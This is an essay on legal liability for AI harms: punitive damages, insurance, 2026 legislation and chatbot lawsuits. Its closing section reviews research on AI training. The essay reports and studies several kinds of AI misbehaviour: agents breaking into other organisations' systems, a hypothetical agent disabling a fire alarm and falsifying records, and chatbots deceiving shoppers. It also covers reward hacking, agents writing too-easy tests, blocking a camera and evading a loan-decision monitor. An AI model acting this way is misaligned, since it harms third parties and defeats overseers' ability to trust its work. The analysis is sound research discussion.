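Weil's example leaves out how likely the smaller harm was. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that anything like the drug trial would happen, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. In the interview, Weil says that courts should spread the cost of the catastrophe across all the cases in which victims can collect. Let q be the probability that a release leads to an uninsurable catastrophe, H the harm it would do, and w the expected number of smaller incidents that lead to payment. The punitive award in each incident, D, then has to satisfy wD = qH, so

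D = qH/w.

Suppose a developer releases an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to manage electricity use in factories. To meet a cost target, the agent switches off a fire alarm and falsifies the record, and a fire does $20 million of damage. The court finds that the release carried a 5 percent chance of such an incident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collapse of the national grid, which would cost $2 trillion. The expected cost of a collapse is $200 million. The punitive award should be that amount divided by the 5 percent chance of an incident, or $4 billion.

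Suppose a precaution costing $50 million would have halved both risks. If the developer owed only compensation, the precaution would save it $500,000 on average, so it would not take it. With the punitive award, the precaution would save it about $100 million, which is also what society would gain.

An award of $4 billion is 200 times the compensation, the same ratio as in Weil's example. American courts generally keep punitive damages below ten times the compensation, and they award them only for malice or recklessness. Weil points out that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. The limit on ratios is harder to remove because the U.S. Supreme Court derived it from the Constitution. If the court could award only nine times the compensation, the precaution would save the developer about $5 million, a tenth of its cost.

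The formula also shows how common smaller incidents have to be. If a developer can pay at most $10 billion, and there are ten smaller incidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can fully account for a catastrophe costing $100 billion. That is equivalent to 10,000 deaths at $10 million a life, a figure American regulators use. With 1,000 incidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for one costing $10 trillion, or a million deaths. Accounting for the death of everyone alive would require about eight million incidents for every catastrophe, or 80,000 if developers could pay $1 trillion, the threshold Weil used in his original paper. Punitive damages might make developers take large disasters seriously, but they could reflect only a tiny part of the cost of human extinction.

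Weil is not very worried about jury mistakes, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But guesses about w that are right on average produce awards that are too high on average, as with the detection multiplier. Jurors who know about the fire may also overestimate how likely it was, as the students did in the Duluth experiment. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks before a failure has given them any evidence about the system. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it does not anchor the award in real harm, since only $20 million of the $4.02 billion reflects damage that happened.

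### Preventing the warning but not the disaster

Preventing the incidents that lead to punitive damages may not make a catastrophe any less likely. Suppose a $10 million software patch stops the agent from touching fire alarms. This prevents nine tenths of the smaller incidents but leaves the risk to the grid unchanged. If the award stays at $4 billion, the patch cuts the developer's expected liability from $201 million to about $20 million. The $50 million precaution would then reduce expected liability by only $10 million, so the developer does not take it. The grid is as unsafe as before, and fewer incidents reveal the danger. A court that knew about the patch could raise the award to $40 billion to restore the incentive, but the developer probably could not pay it.

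Weil accepts that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may do little to prevent large ones. He proposes that punitive damages depend on how much precautions against the harm in court would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. The patch was the cheapest way to prevent the factory fire but does nothing to protect the grid, so under his rule the court should award little or nothing in punitive damages. The developer then has no reason to buy the patch, so the warnings continue.

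However, the developer also has no reason to protect the grid unless liability for other incidents gives it one. The incidents most likely to do so are those with no cheap fix, such as an agent deceiving its monitoring software when the only remedy is to make the agent more honest. If such incidents are rare, the awards again have to be larger than anyone can pay. Weil's weighting therefore removes the reward for the wrong precaution, but it can reward the right one only if some incidents whose damages a developer can pay share their causes with the catastrophe. Weil sees no strong reason to doubt that some will. If they prove rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for new medicines.

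### Regulation, caps and insurers

Weil was answering an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a way to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. According to Weil, they argue that courts adapt slowly, that overconfident developers may ignore the threat of liability, and that damages cannot deal with very large harms. Weil replies that legislatures can set the liability rules in advance and that insurers can correct overconfidence. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, so no regulator can write rules that would guarantee their safety.

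That last reply is a good argument against relying on detailed safety rules. It is weaker against giving a regulator the power to block a release, because a regulator can judge a system too dangerous without knowing how to fix it. Weil's own insurance requirement would give insurers similar power. Both sides want some liability as well as some control before release. In Shavell's model of liability and regulation, using both is also better when injurers can escape part of what they owe.

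Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a narrower kind of strict liability, modelled on the rules for nuclear power. It would apply only to events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and thinks that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers scale back their work rather than take more care.

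But doing less may be the right response, as it was for the haulier whose trips did more harm than good. Trout's argument for a cap therefore depends on frontier AI bringing large benefits to people who don't pay for it, which he expects. Weil rejects the nuclear model because he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims.

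They agree that insurance should be compulsory. Trout points out that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, since they spend less on safety and release sooner. A compulsory premium replaces a distant, uncertain cost with a certain one, which even overly optimistic developers have to pay.

Insurance can also make people careless. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' inspections, conditions and safety research outweigh the insured firm's weaker incentive to take care. He expects this mainly for catastrophes that would hurt people other than the firm's customers, because the market does little to discourage those. Critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers that charged too little to win business, or encouraged clients to meet requirements superficially and hide information.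 Trout proposes a single specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, preferably owned jointly by the main developers. He thinks it would not come about unless the law required it. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the conclusion, although he states that the company did not fund the article.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents currently comes from existing policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't account for it. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies rather than charge for the risk. Past claims are a poor guide to future ones, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. Three companies also supply the models for over 80 percent of deployments, so a single defect could lead to claims from many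 policyholders at once.

The report, which Weil co-wrote with many others, concludes that businesses could have billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers work together, but that the largest risks will need other arrangements, such as government support. If a legislature adopted Weil's requirement now, developers might be unable to buy enough cover at any price. The requirement would then effectively ban the most dangerous systems for any developer that could not cover the risk itself.

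### Would liability deter useful innovation?

Weil argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when the expected harm exceeds the benefits. But as with Shavell's blasting firm, it can also discourage innovation whose benefits exceed the expected harm if many of those benefits go to people who pay nothing for them, such as researchers who build on AI-designed medicines.

Weil would reward such benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes. Subsidies target those benefits better than excusing developers from liability, which would help a careless maker of worthless products as much as a careful maker of medicines. But this approach works only if legislators provide subsidies of roughly the right size, and they could easily impose liability without doing so.

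Mistaken verdicts can also do harm. The Bendectin cases drove a harmless medicine off the American market, even without a punitive award in the billions. Rubin and Shepherd's warning about products that save lives could also apply to AI systems that detect disease or find security flaws. Legal scholars whose work Trout reviews also worry that liability could delay safer technology, but they are unsure how large the effect would be. Some developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. They would still be liable to people they hurt elsewhere, as Weil notes, but a victim may struggle to collect from a company with few assets in the victim's country.

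### Developer, deployer and user

One company may train a general-purpose AI model, a second may adapt it for a particular task, and a third may sell the result. In his AXRP interview, Weil says victims could sue all three. Each would be strictly liable if its own part in the process was abnormally dangerous, and otherwise liable only for negligence.

Trout would make only the developer liable for catastrophes, which simplifies lawsuits and lets insurers concentrate their money on fewer policies. He cites research suggesting that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that operators can do less as systems become more autonomous. But suppose a hospital could prevent $60,000 of expected harm by spending $10,000 to check an AI agent's prescriptions. If only the developer is liable, the hospital has no financial reason to check them unless its contract gives it one. Exclusive liability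 is therefore easier to defend for Trout's narrow class of catastrophes than for ordinary accidents.

Blame is harder to divide when the companies involved are in different countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Some contributions to harm are so indirect that no victim could plausibly sue over them. Weil's example is a company that publishes a model its rivals learn from, so that a leading developer feels it has to hurry and releases something unsafe.

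### The law in December 2026

The European Union is about to extend strict liability to AI, but only for defective products. In the United States, the main federal proposals base liability on some judgment of the developer's conduct or product.

| Measure | Latest status | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|
| EU: revised Product Liability Directive | Enacted in 2024; due to apply from 9 December 2026 | Strict liability for defective software, including AI |
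| EU: AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault |
| UK: Law Commission proposal | Consultation open until 14 January 2027 | Would extend strict product liability to software and AI |
| California: AB 316 | Enacted; in force since January 2026 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
| California: SB 813 | Did not pass in 2025 | Would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims |
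| US Congress: AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal law |
| US Senate: duty of care | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Would require reasonable precautions against catastrophic risks |
| US Senate: Josh Hawley's bill on AI agents | Announced in September 2026 | Would make companies and users liable for recklessness |
| US House: Democratic draft | Released on 7 October 2026 | Would make it easier for victims to sue developers |
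| Illinois: bill backed by OpenAI | Proposed in 2026 | Would limit developers' liability for "critical harms" |

Under the EU directive, a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them (Cutajar, *Defective By Design*, 2026). Courts can order the developer to hand over evidence and, if it refuses, can presume that the product was defective. This should help victims of systems whose workings only the developer understands. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that developers will be liable for defects caused by later updates or missing security updates, and that a hacker's involvement will not reduce what they owe.

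A company that substantially modifies someone else's product, including software, can also become liable under the directive as if it were the manufacturer, according to Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?*. But only individuals can claim, so a business could not use the directive to recover its losses if an AI agent damaged its systems. Several countries were late in writing the directive into national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had done so by June 2026, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

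In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) sees the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive as part of a shift from liability towards rules that developers must follow in advance. Negotiations in the US Senate point in a similar direction. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, says the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. It also says President Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

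The Senate plan would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Depending on the wording, this could block lawsuits under state law. Similarly, in the glyphosate ruling, federal approval of a label was enough to defeat a claim over cancer. Weil recommends that any new regulation expressly preserve the right to sue.

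Hawley, a Republican senator, has outlined a bill that would make AI companies liable only for designing agents recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. This is narrower than strict liability, although his statement that AI companies should pay for what they break sounds like strict liability. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would add little for a victim who can already sue for negligence. Its criminal penalties could matter more. They would apply to companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards.

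AB 316 removes an easy excuse, but the victim still has to prove negligence or a defect. The Illinois bill goes in the opposite direction from Weil's proposal. Developers already have too little to lose from disasters such as those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, and the bill would protect them from liability for such disasters if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

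### Chatbots and a bankrupt defendant

Lawsuits over chatbots have begun to show how often victims can get compensation. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her claims included wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Other families also sued, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle several of the cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were secret and that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

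People notice a death, and a saved conversation shows exactly what a chatbot wrote. If a chatbot makes thousands of people a little lonelier, few of them will connect the change with the app, and none will have a loss worth suing over. Even after a death, it is hard to prove that the chatbot caused it, because suicide usually has several causes and a transcript cannot show whether the child would have lived without the chatbot. The settlements left that question undecided, so other developers learned little about what a jury would make them pay.

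Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each. The company blamed high development costs as well as the lawsuits, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

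In early December, Character.ai announced that it would sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and license technology to Disney for $20 million. A judge still had to approve both sales, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Other payments were much larger. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the company's technology and hire its founders and some of its researchers, according to the Russian news site iXBT (2026). Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney had hired 66 of the 86 remaining employees and was expected to pay them $180 million over three years.

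Under the proposed sale to Disney, legal claims would stay with the old company. The judge did not approve the liability protection that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, though a court may consider it later. For anyone with a claim, the result resembles a manufacturer leaving its liabilities in a company with few assets, though neither deal was necessarily an attempt to avoid victims, since AI companies compete fiercely for staff. Much of an AI firm's value lies in people who can leave, so an asset requirement or a bond would have to hold back money before they do. Google may be the best hope for some families, since a court had allowed a claim against it to proceed.

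The lawsuits against Character.ai may have made its app safer. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that Character.ai introduced new limits for minors. But state governments were also investigating the company and legislators were writing new rules, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to liability.

### Intrusions by AI agents

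In 2026, two leading developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which had made the attack public four days earlier. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during security tests, some as early as April.

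Under strict liability, the developers would owe compensation even if they had set up the tests carefully. Causation should be easier to prove than in the chatbot cases, because computers record what an agent did. But the developer holds many of those records, and a victim may be unable to tell an agent from a human hacker. If the developer says nothing, the victim may never know whom to sue.

Weil's punitive damages could make developers more inclined to hide incidents. A developer that admits to an intrusion costing the victim $1 million might face an award of billions for the larger risk that the intrusion revealed. Courts could again charge developers less for incidents they report themselves. But the punitive award is supposed to cover the catastrophe as well as the intrusion, so if most developers report and pay only compensation, hardly any will pay for the larger risk.

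A large developer can easily pay for the investigation and repairs after an intrusion like these, but compensation alone is probably too small to change its behaviour, which is why Weil would add punitive damages. A jury would have to decide whether the intrusion showed that the system might one day cause a catastrophe or mainly that the test was badly designed. Better isolation of the test computers might have been the cheapest way to prevent the intrusion, but it would do little to make the same system safe after release. If isolation was the cheapest way, Weil's weighting would keep the award small.

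## Does feedback from harm correct values?

If a court made OpenAI pay for the attack that its agents probably carried out on Hugging Face, the company would lose money, but the agents would not change unless OpenAI retrained them. Yudkowsky's claim that reality corrects beliefs but not goals therefore needs testing separately on the firms that pay for harm and on AI systems.

### Making indifference expensive

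The asbestos producers fit Yudkowsky's claim well. Their own research corrected any belief that the dust was harmless, but it did not make them care about the people who breathed it. They kept selling asbestos, and doing so did not make any of their predictions wrong.

Liability can change this by making other people's injuries a cost to the firm. A producer that cares only about profit then has to predict how many workers will fall ill, because underestimating the number will lose it money. It may still be as indifferent to them as before, but acting on that indifference is now an expensive mistake, and experience does correct mistakes of that kind.

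A firm will also find it harder to avoid liability for an injury than to pass an inspection it should fail. Suppose the haulier can satisfy an inspector by spending 20 on paint and a good presentation, while a brake check costs 100 and cuts expected harm from 400 to 200 a trip. If the only penalty is a fine for failing the inspection, the haulier buys the paint. Under strict liability, the paint saves it nothing because it doesn't prevent accidents. If victims trace a share d of accidents to the haulier, the brake check saves it 200d in expected damages, so it is worth buying when d is more than half.

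Elsewhere in his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot tell from inspecting an advanced system's output whether its consequences will be good, because too much happens between the output and its effects. Waiting for harm also avoids this problem, because a sanction based on actual consequences doesn't require anyone to predict them.

### Prices and prohibitions

A firm that pays for harm learns what the harm costs, which is different from learning that causing it was wrong. Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, examined this difference in a 1984 article, "Prices and Sanctions". According to "The Carrot and the Stick", a 1985 review in the magazine *Regulation*, he defines a price as money owed for doing something permitted and a sanction, more narrowly than usual, as a penalty for doing something forbidden. Under these definitions, strict liability is typically a price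 and negligence liability a sanction.

People respond differently to prohibitions and prices. With a prohibition, the penalty jumps as soon as someone crosses the line, so most people focus more on where the line is than on the exact size of the penalty. A price has no such jump, and people weigh it against what they gain. Cooter recommends prices when officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best, and prohibitions when the reverse is true.

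Under strict liability, a blasting firm that breaks a neighbour's windows and pays for them has done nothing forbidden. If its work becomes more valuable, the firm may reasonably break more windows. This is acceptable for windows, but *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis* (Cooter, 1999) explains why the law does not treat every harm this way. A parent may feel that no sum could make up for the death of a child, or that comparing money with a child's life makes no sense.

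For such losses, he would set damages high enough to make people follow the community's standard of care. If the standard requires spending B to reduce the probability of a death by p, the injurer should owe B/p. A standard that requires spending $100 to prevent a 1-in-10,000 risk of death therefore implies damages of $1 million. This gives a firm the right incentive to meet the standard. The firm pays only after a death, but the amount comes from people's views about how it should behave.

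The law can also influence people without penalising them. Cooter (2000), in *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law*, reports that pavements in Berkeley became much cleaner after the town required owners to clean up after their dogs, although officials never issued a citation. He thinks people became more willing to complain and owners anticipated this. He says people have internalised a norm if they will give something up to obey it, while others obey only when it is to their advantage. We can't tell from this case which kind of owner changed, since avoiding an angry neighbour is also an advantage. The Berkeley law was also a prohibition, whereas strict liability makes careful and careless injurers pay alike. If laws can change values by declaring conduct wrong, strict liability therefore seems badly suited to changing them.

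### Careful on one road

A firm that cares only about what it must pay has no reason to avoid harms it isn't liable for, and little reason to avoid harms that victims seldom trace to it. Suppose the haulier drives through a town, where victims trace every accident, and along an unlit country road, where they trace one in ten. On either route, the brake check costs 100 and reduces expected harm by 200.

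| Route | What the check saves in expected damages | Haulier that minds only the bill | Haulier that minds the harm as if it were its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 200 | Checks the brakes | Checks the brakes |
| Unlit road | 20 | Does not | Checks the brakes |

Suppose a regulator sees only the town route and starts out thinking the haulier is equally likely to be either kind. After 30 years of careful driving in town, the odds are still even, because both kinds would have driven carefully there. The record is therefore no evidence of why the haulier takes care. Yudkowsky's point 21 describes the same situation, in which a system behaves well on every case its trainers test and pursues different goals elsewhere.

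A detection multiplier of ten for accidents on the unlit road would make the haulier check its brakes there too. But the court would have to know how rarely victims trace accidents on that road to the haulier, and a haulier that cares only about what it has to pay would have a reason to look for another route where the court doesn't know how rarely this happens.

### From the company to the model

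A judgment against an AI developer raises its costs, and the developer will look for the cheapest way to reduce them. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice costs its developer 10 million a year in damages. Blocking medical questions would lose the developer 1 million in business, while training the model to give good advice would cost 4 million. Either would end the claims, so the developer blocks the questions. Patients are safer, but the model would still give the same bad advice to anyone who got past the block.

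Even a developer that decides to retrain its model cannot use lawsuits as the training signal, because training takes thousands of examples and lawsuits are few and slow. Yudkowsky adds that nobody can train a system by letting it do lethal things and penalising it afterwards. Developers therefore need a substitute for harm that they can collect quickly and safely, and the effect on the model depends on how well that substitute represents real harm.

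### Rating advice after the purchase

The usual substitute for feedback from harm is human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Raters normally judge an answer right away, so they have to guess how its advice will turn out, and the model can influence that guess by sounding optimistic.

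Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether it helps to show raters the consequences of advice before they rate it. They trained small language models to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper, chose a product or none, and rated the chatbot. In ordinary training, it gave the rating immediately. In the new method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it was first shown something about how the purchase had turned out, such as whether a television had the resolution the shopper needed. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

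They also scored the purchases. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying 1,000 when 800 would have been enough scored 0.8. During training with immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero, whereas both rose during training with hindsight. Asked about 8K televisions when none was available, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the available televisions were 8K, while one trained with hindsight said that none were.

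Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots and rate them from 1 to 5, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
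| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they knew what they had bought. This is good evidence that later results can correct a kind of deception that immediate approval rewards. Hindsight misled the students who judged the Duluth drawbridge because their task was to judge how a decision had looked beforehand. A shopper only has to say whether the television is suitable, much as a court under strict liability doesn't have to judge how careful the injurer was.

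However, the task was favourable to the method. The researchers had set each shopper's requirement, so nobody had to decide what counted as a good outcome, and the outcome was easy to check. The chatbot also had no way to change it. Liang and colleagues argue that the method removes the incentive to deceive even if the simulated results are inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's words cannot affect them. But a simulator that leaves out a harm gives the model no reason to avoid it, and longer chains of cause and effect are harder to simulate, as they acknowledge.

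Training with hindsight also brought some improvement on tasks unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the average score rose from 0.44 before training to 0.50 with hindsight, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. A measure of how often the model deferred to users' opinions fell only from 0.685 to 0.667. The training seems to have made the model somewhat more truthful in general, though these tests measure what it says, not its goals.

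### Rewards from an automatic check

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater with a program that checks each answer, for example by running the model's code. Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning has come from this kind of training. Earlier, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Hunter Lightman and colleagues in 2023 studied rewarding each step of a mathematical solution as an alternative to rewarding the final answer.

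A model might pass this kind of check by using a shortcut, though not by flattery. Suppose honest attempts at a programming task solve it and pass the tests 60 percent of the time, while a shortcut that solves nothing passes 95 percent of the time. If training moves the model from honest attempts to the shortcut, its average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.95 while the share of tasks it solves falls from 60 percent to zero. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes rising reward with falling performance as the signature of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not want. It reports, for example, that models trained with automatic checks often list the label of each example instead of finding the general rule they were supposed to find. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which coding agents often exploited the tests when the task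 was impossible.

Researchers can seldom measure exactly how much damage a flawed check does in training, because they do not know the true quality of every output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks whose written policies a computer can apply exactly. Training on one flawed version of the check led to worse true performance than training on the exact check in every repetition of the experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. Models exploited another flawed check even more. Few real tasks have rules this precise, so the size of the loss may be different elsewhere, but the comparison is good evidence that the flaw caused the loss.

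Developers can repair some flaws in the checking program before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking the program with unusual inputs to test, for instance, whether it accepts a printed message as proof that code works. This can reveal mistakes in a check, but not a harm that nobody thought to check for, because the program is an evaluator that applies criteria its designers chose beforehand. People who later use faulty code will discover that it fails, but only after the model has been rewarded for writing it.

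### Approving each step

An agent that acts over several steps may also be able to weaken the check that will later decide its reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action so as to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, the later terms are future rewards, and γ determines how much they count. The agent can therefore gain from a step that only makes later rewards easier to get. Their alternative, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), maximises only

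r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The overseer looks ahead on the agent's behalf, without waiting for the actual results.

In one experiment, an agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that were too easy. For example, it could test a prime-checking program only on primes, so code that always answered "yes" would pass. The agent earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests that it had not written. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better code. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

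Farquhar and colleagues also used a simple grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. Agents trained to plan far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera and then collected the reward twice, but a fully short-sighted agent did not.

In another experiment, agents made loan decisions and were supposed to ignore applicants' nationality, even though using it raised their reward. Agents given ordinary training learned to use it without triggering a monitor, while agents trained with MONA did not learn to do this. But when the researchers based approval on the simulated result of each loan decision, agents trained with MONA began to use nationality too.

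Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a warning about methods like RLHS. The shopping study dealt with deception in a single piece of advice, which MONA cannot prevent. In the loan experiment, the agent prepared the information used for a later decision, so it could influence the result that earned approval. The two findings can therefore both be right. Later results are useful feedback unless the agent can affect how they come to be recorded as good, which makes them risky to use.

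Approval also has a drawback, because the overseer has to recognise a good step in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. For the same reason, a court cannot reward the haulier for choosing its most patient driver. An agent trained with MONA also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of January 2025, which they thought too limited to justify the loss of performance. That advice is due for review after the intrusions of 2026.

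### What survives of Yudkowsky's argument

His objections to human evaluators are weaker when an injury is obvious and the victim is independent, because the injurer then gains little by deceiving an inspector. The shopping study found a similar benefit in AI training. But deception can still benefit an injurer who can influence how somebody traces, simulates or records the result.

Point 21 is too strong as a claim about how firms behave. Once courts make firms pay for the harm they cause, a firm with bad priorities can lose money by following them. It may then behave as well as a firm with good priorities, at least where victims trace the harm to the firm and the firm can pay.

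If liability changed a company's priorities, the change should last after the threat of payment is gone. Akey and Appel found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose once their parent companies gained protection from liability. Liability had apparently kept emissions down without making those companies care about pollution for its own sake. Some managers may still come to believe in the precautions that liability first made them take, but a study of emissions cannot detect that.

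The argument is strongest for a model's values. Yudkowsky claims that even an exact training signal need not produce a system that pursues what the signal measures. His main evidence is human evolution, which is a single case and differs in many ways from how developers train AI. The improvement in truthfulness outside shopping is slight evidence that good training can carry over to new situations. Neither comes close to settling how a much more capable system would behave. Feedback from harm cannot settle it either if the first serious failure kills everyone, because nobody would be left to correct the system.

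For ordinary accidents, good behaviour is enough, whatever the motive. A cyclist in town is as safe near a haulier that wants to avoid paying damages as near one that cares about cyclists. The haulier's motive matters on an unlit road, where a collision could go unseen, and it matters more if the haulier can prevent detection, as the agent in the grid world did when it blocked the camera.
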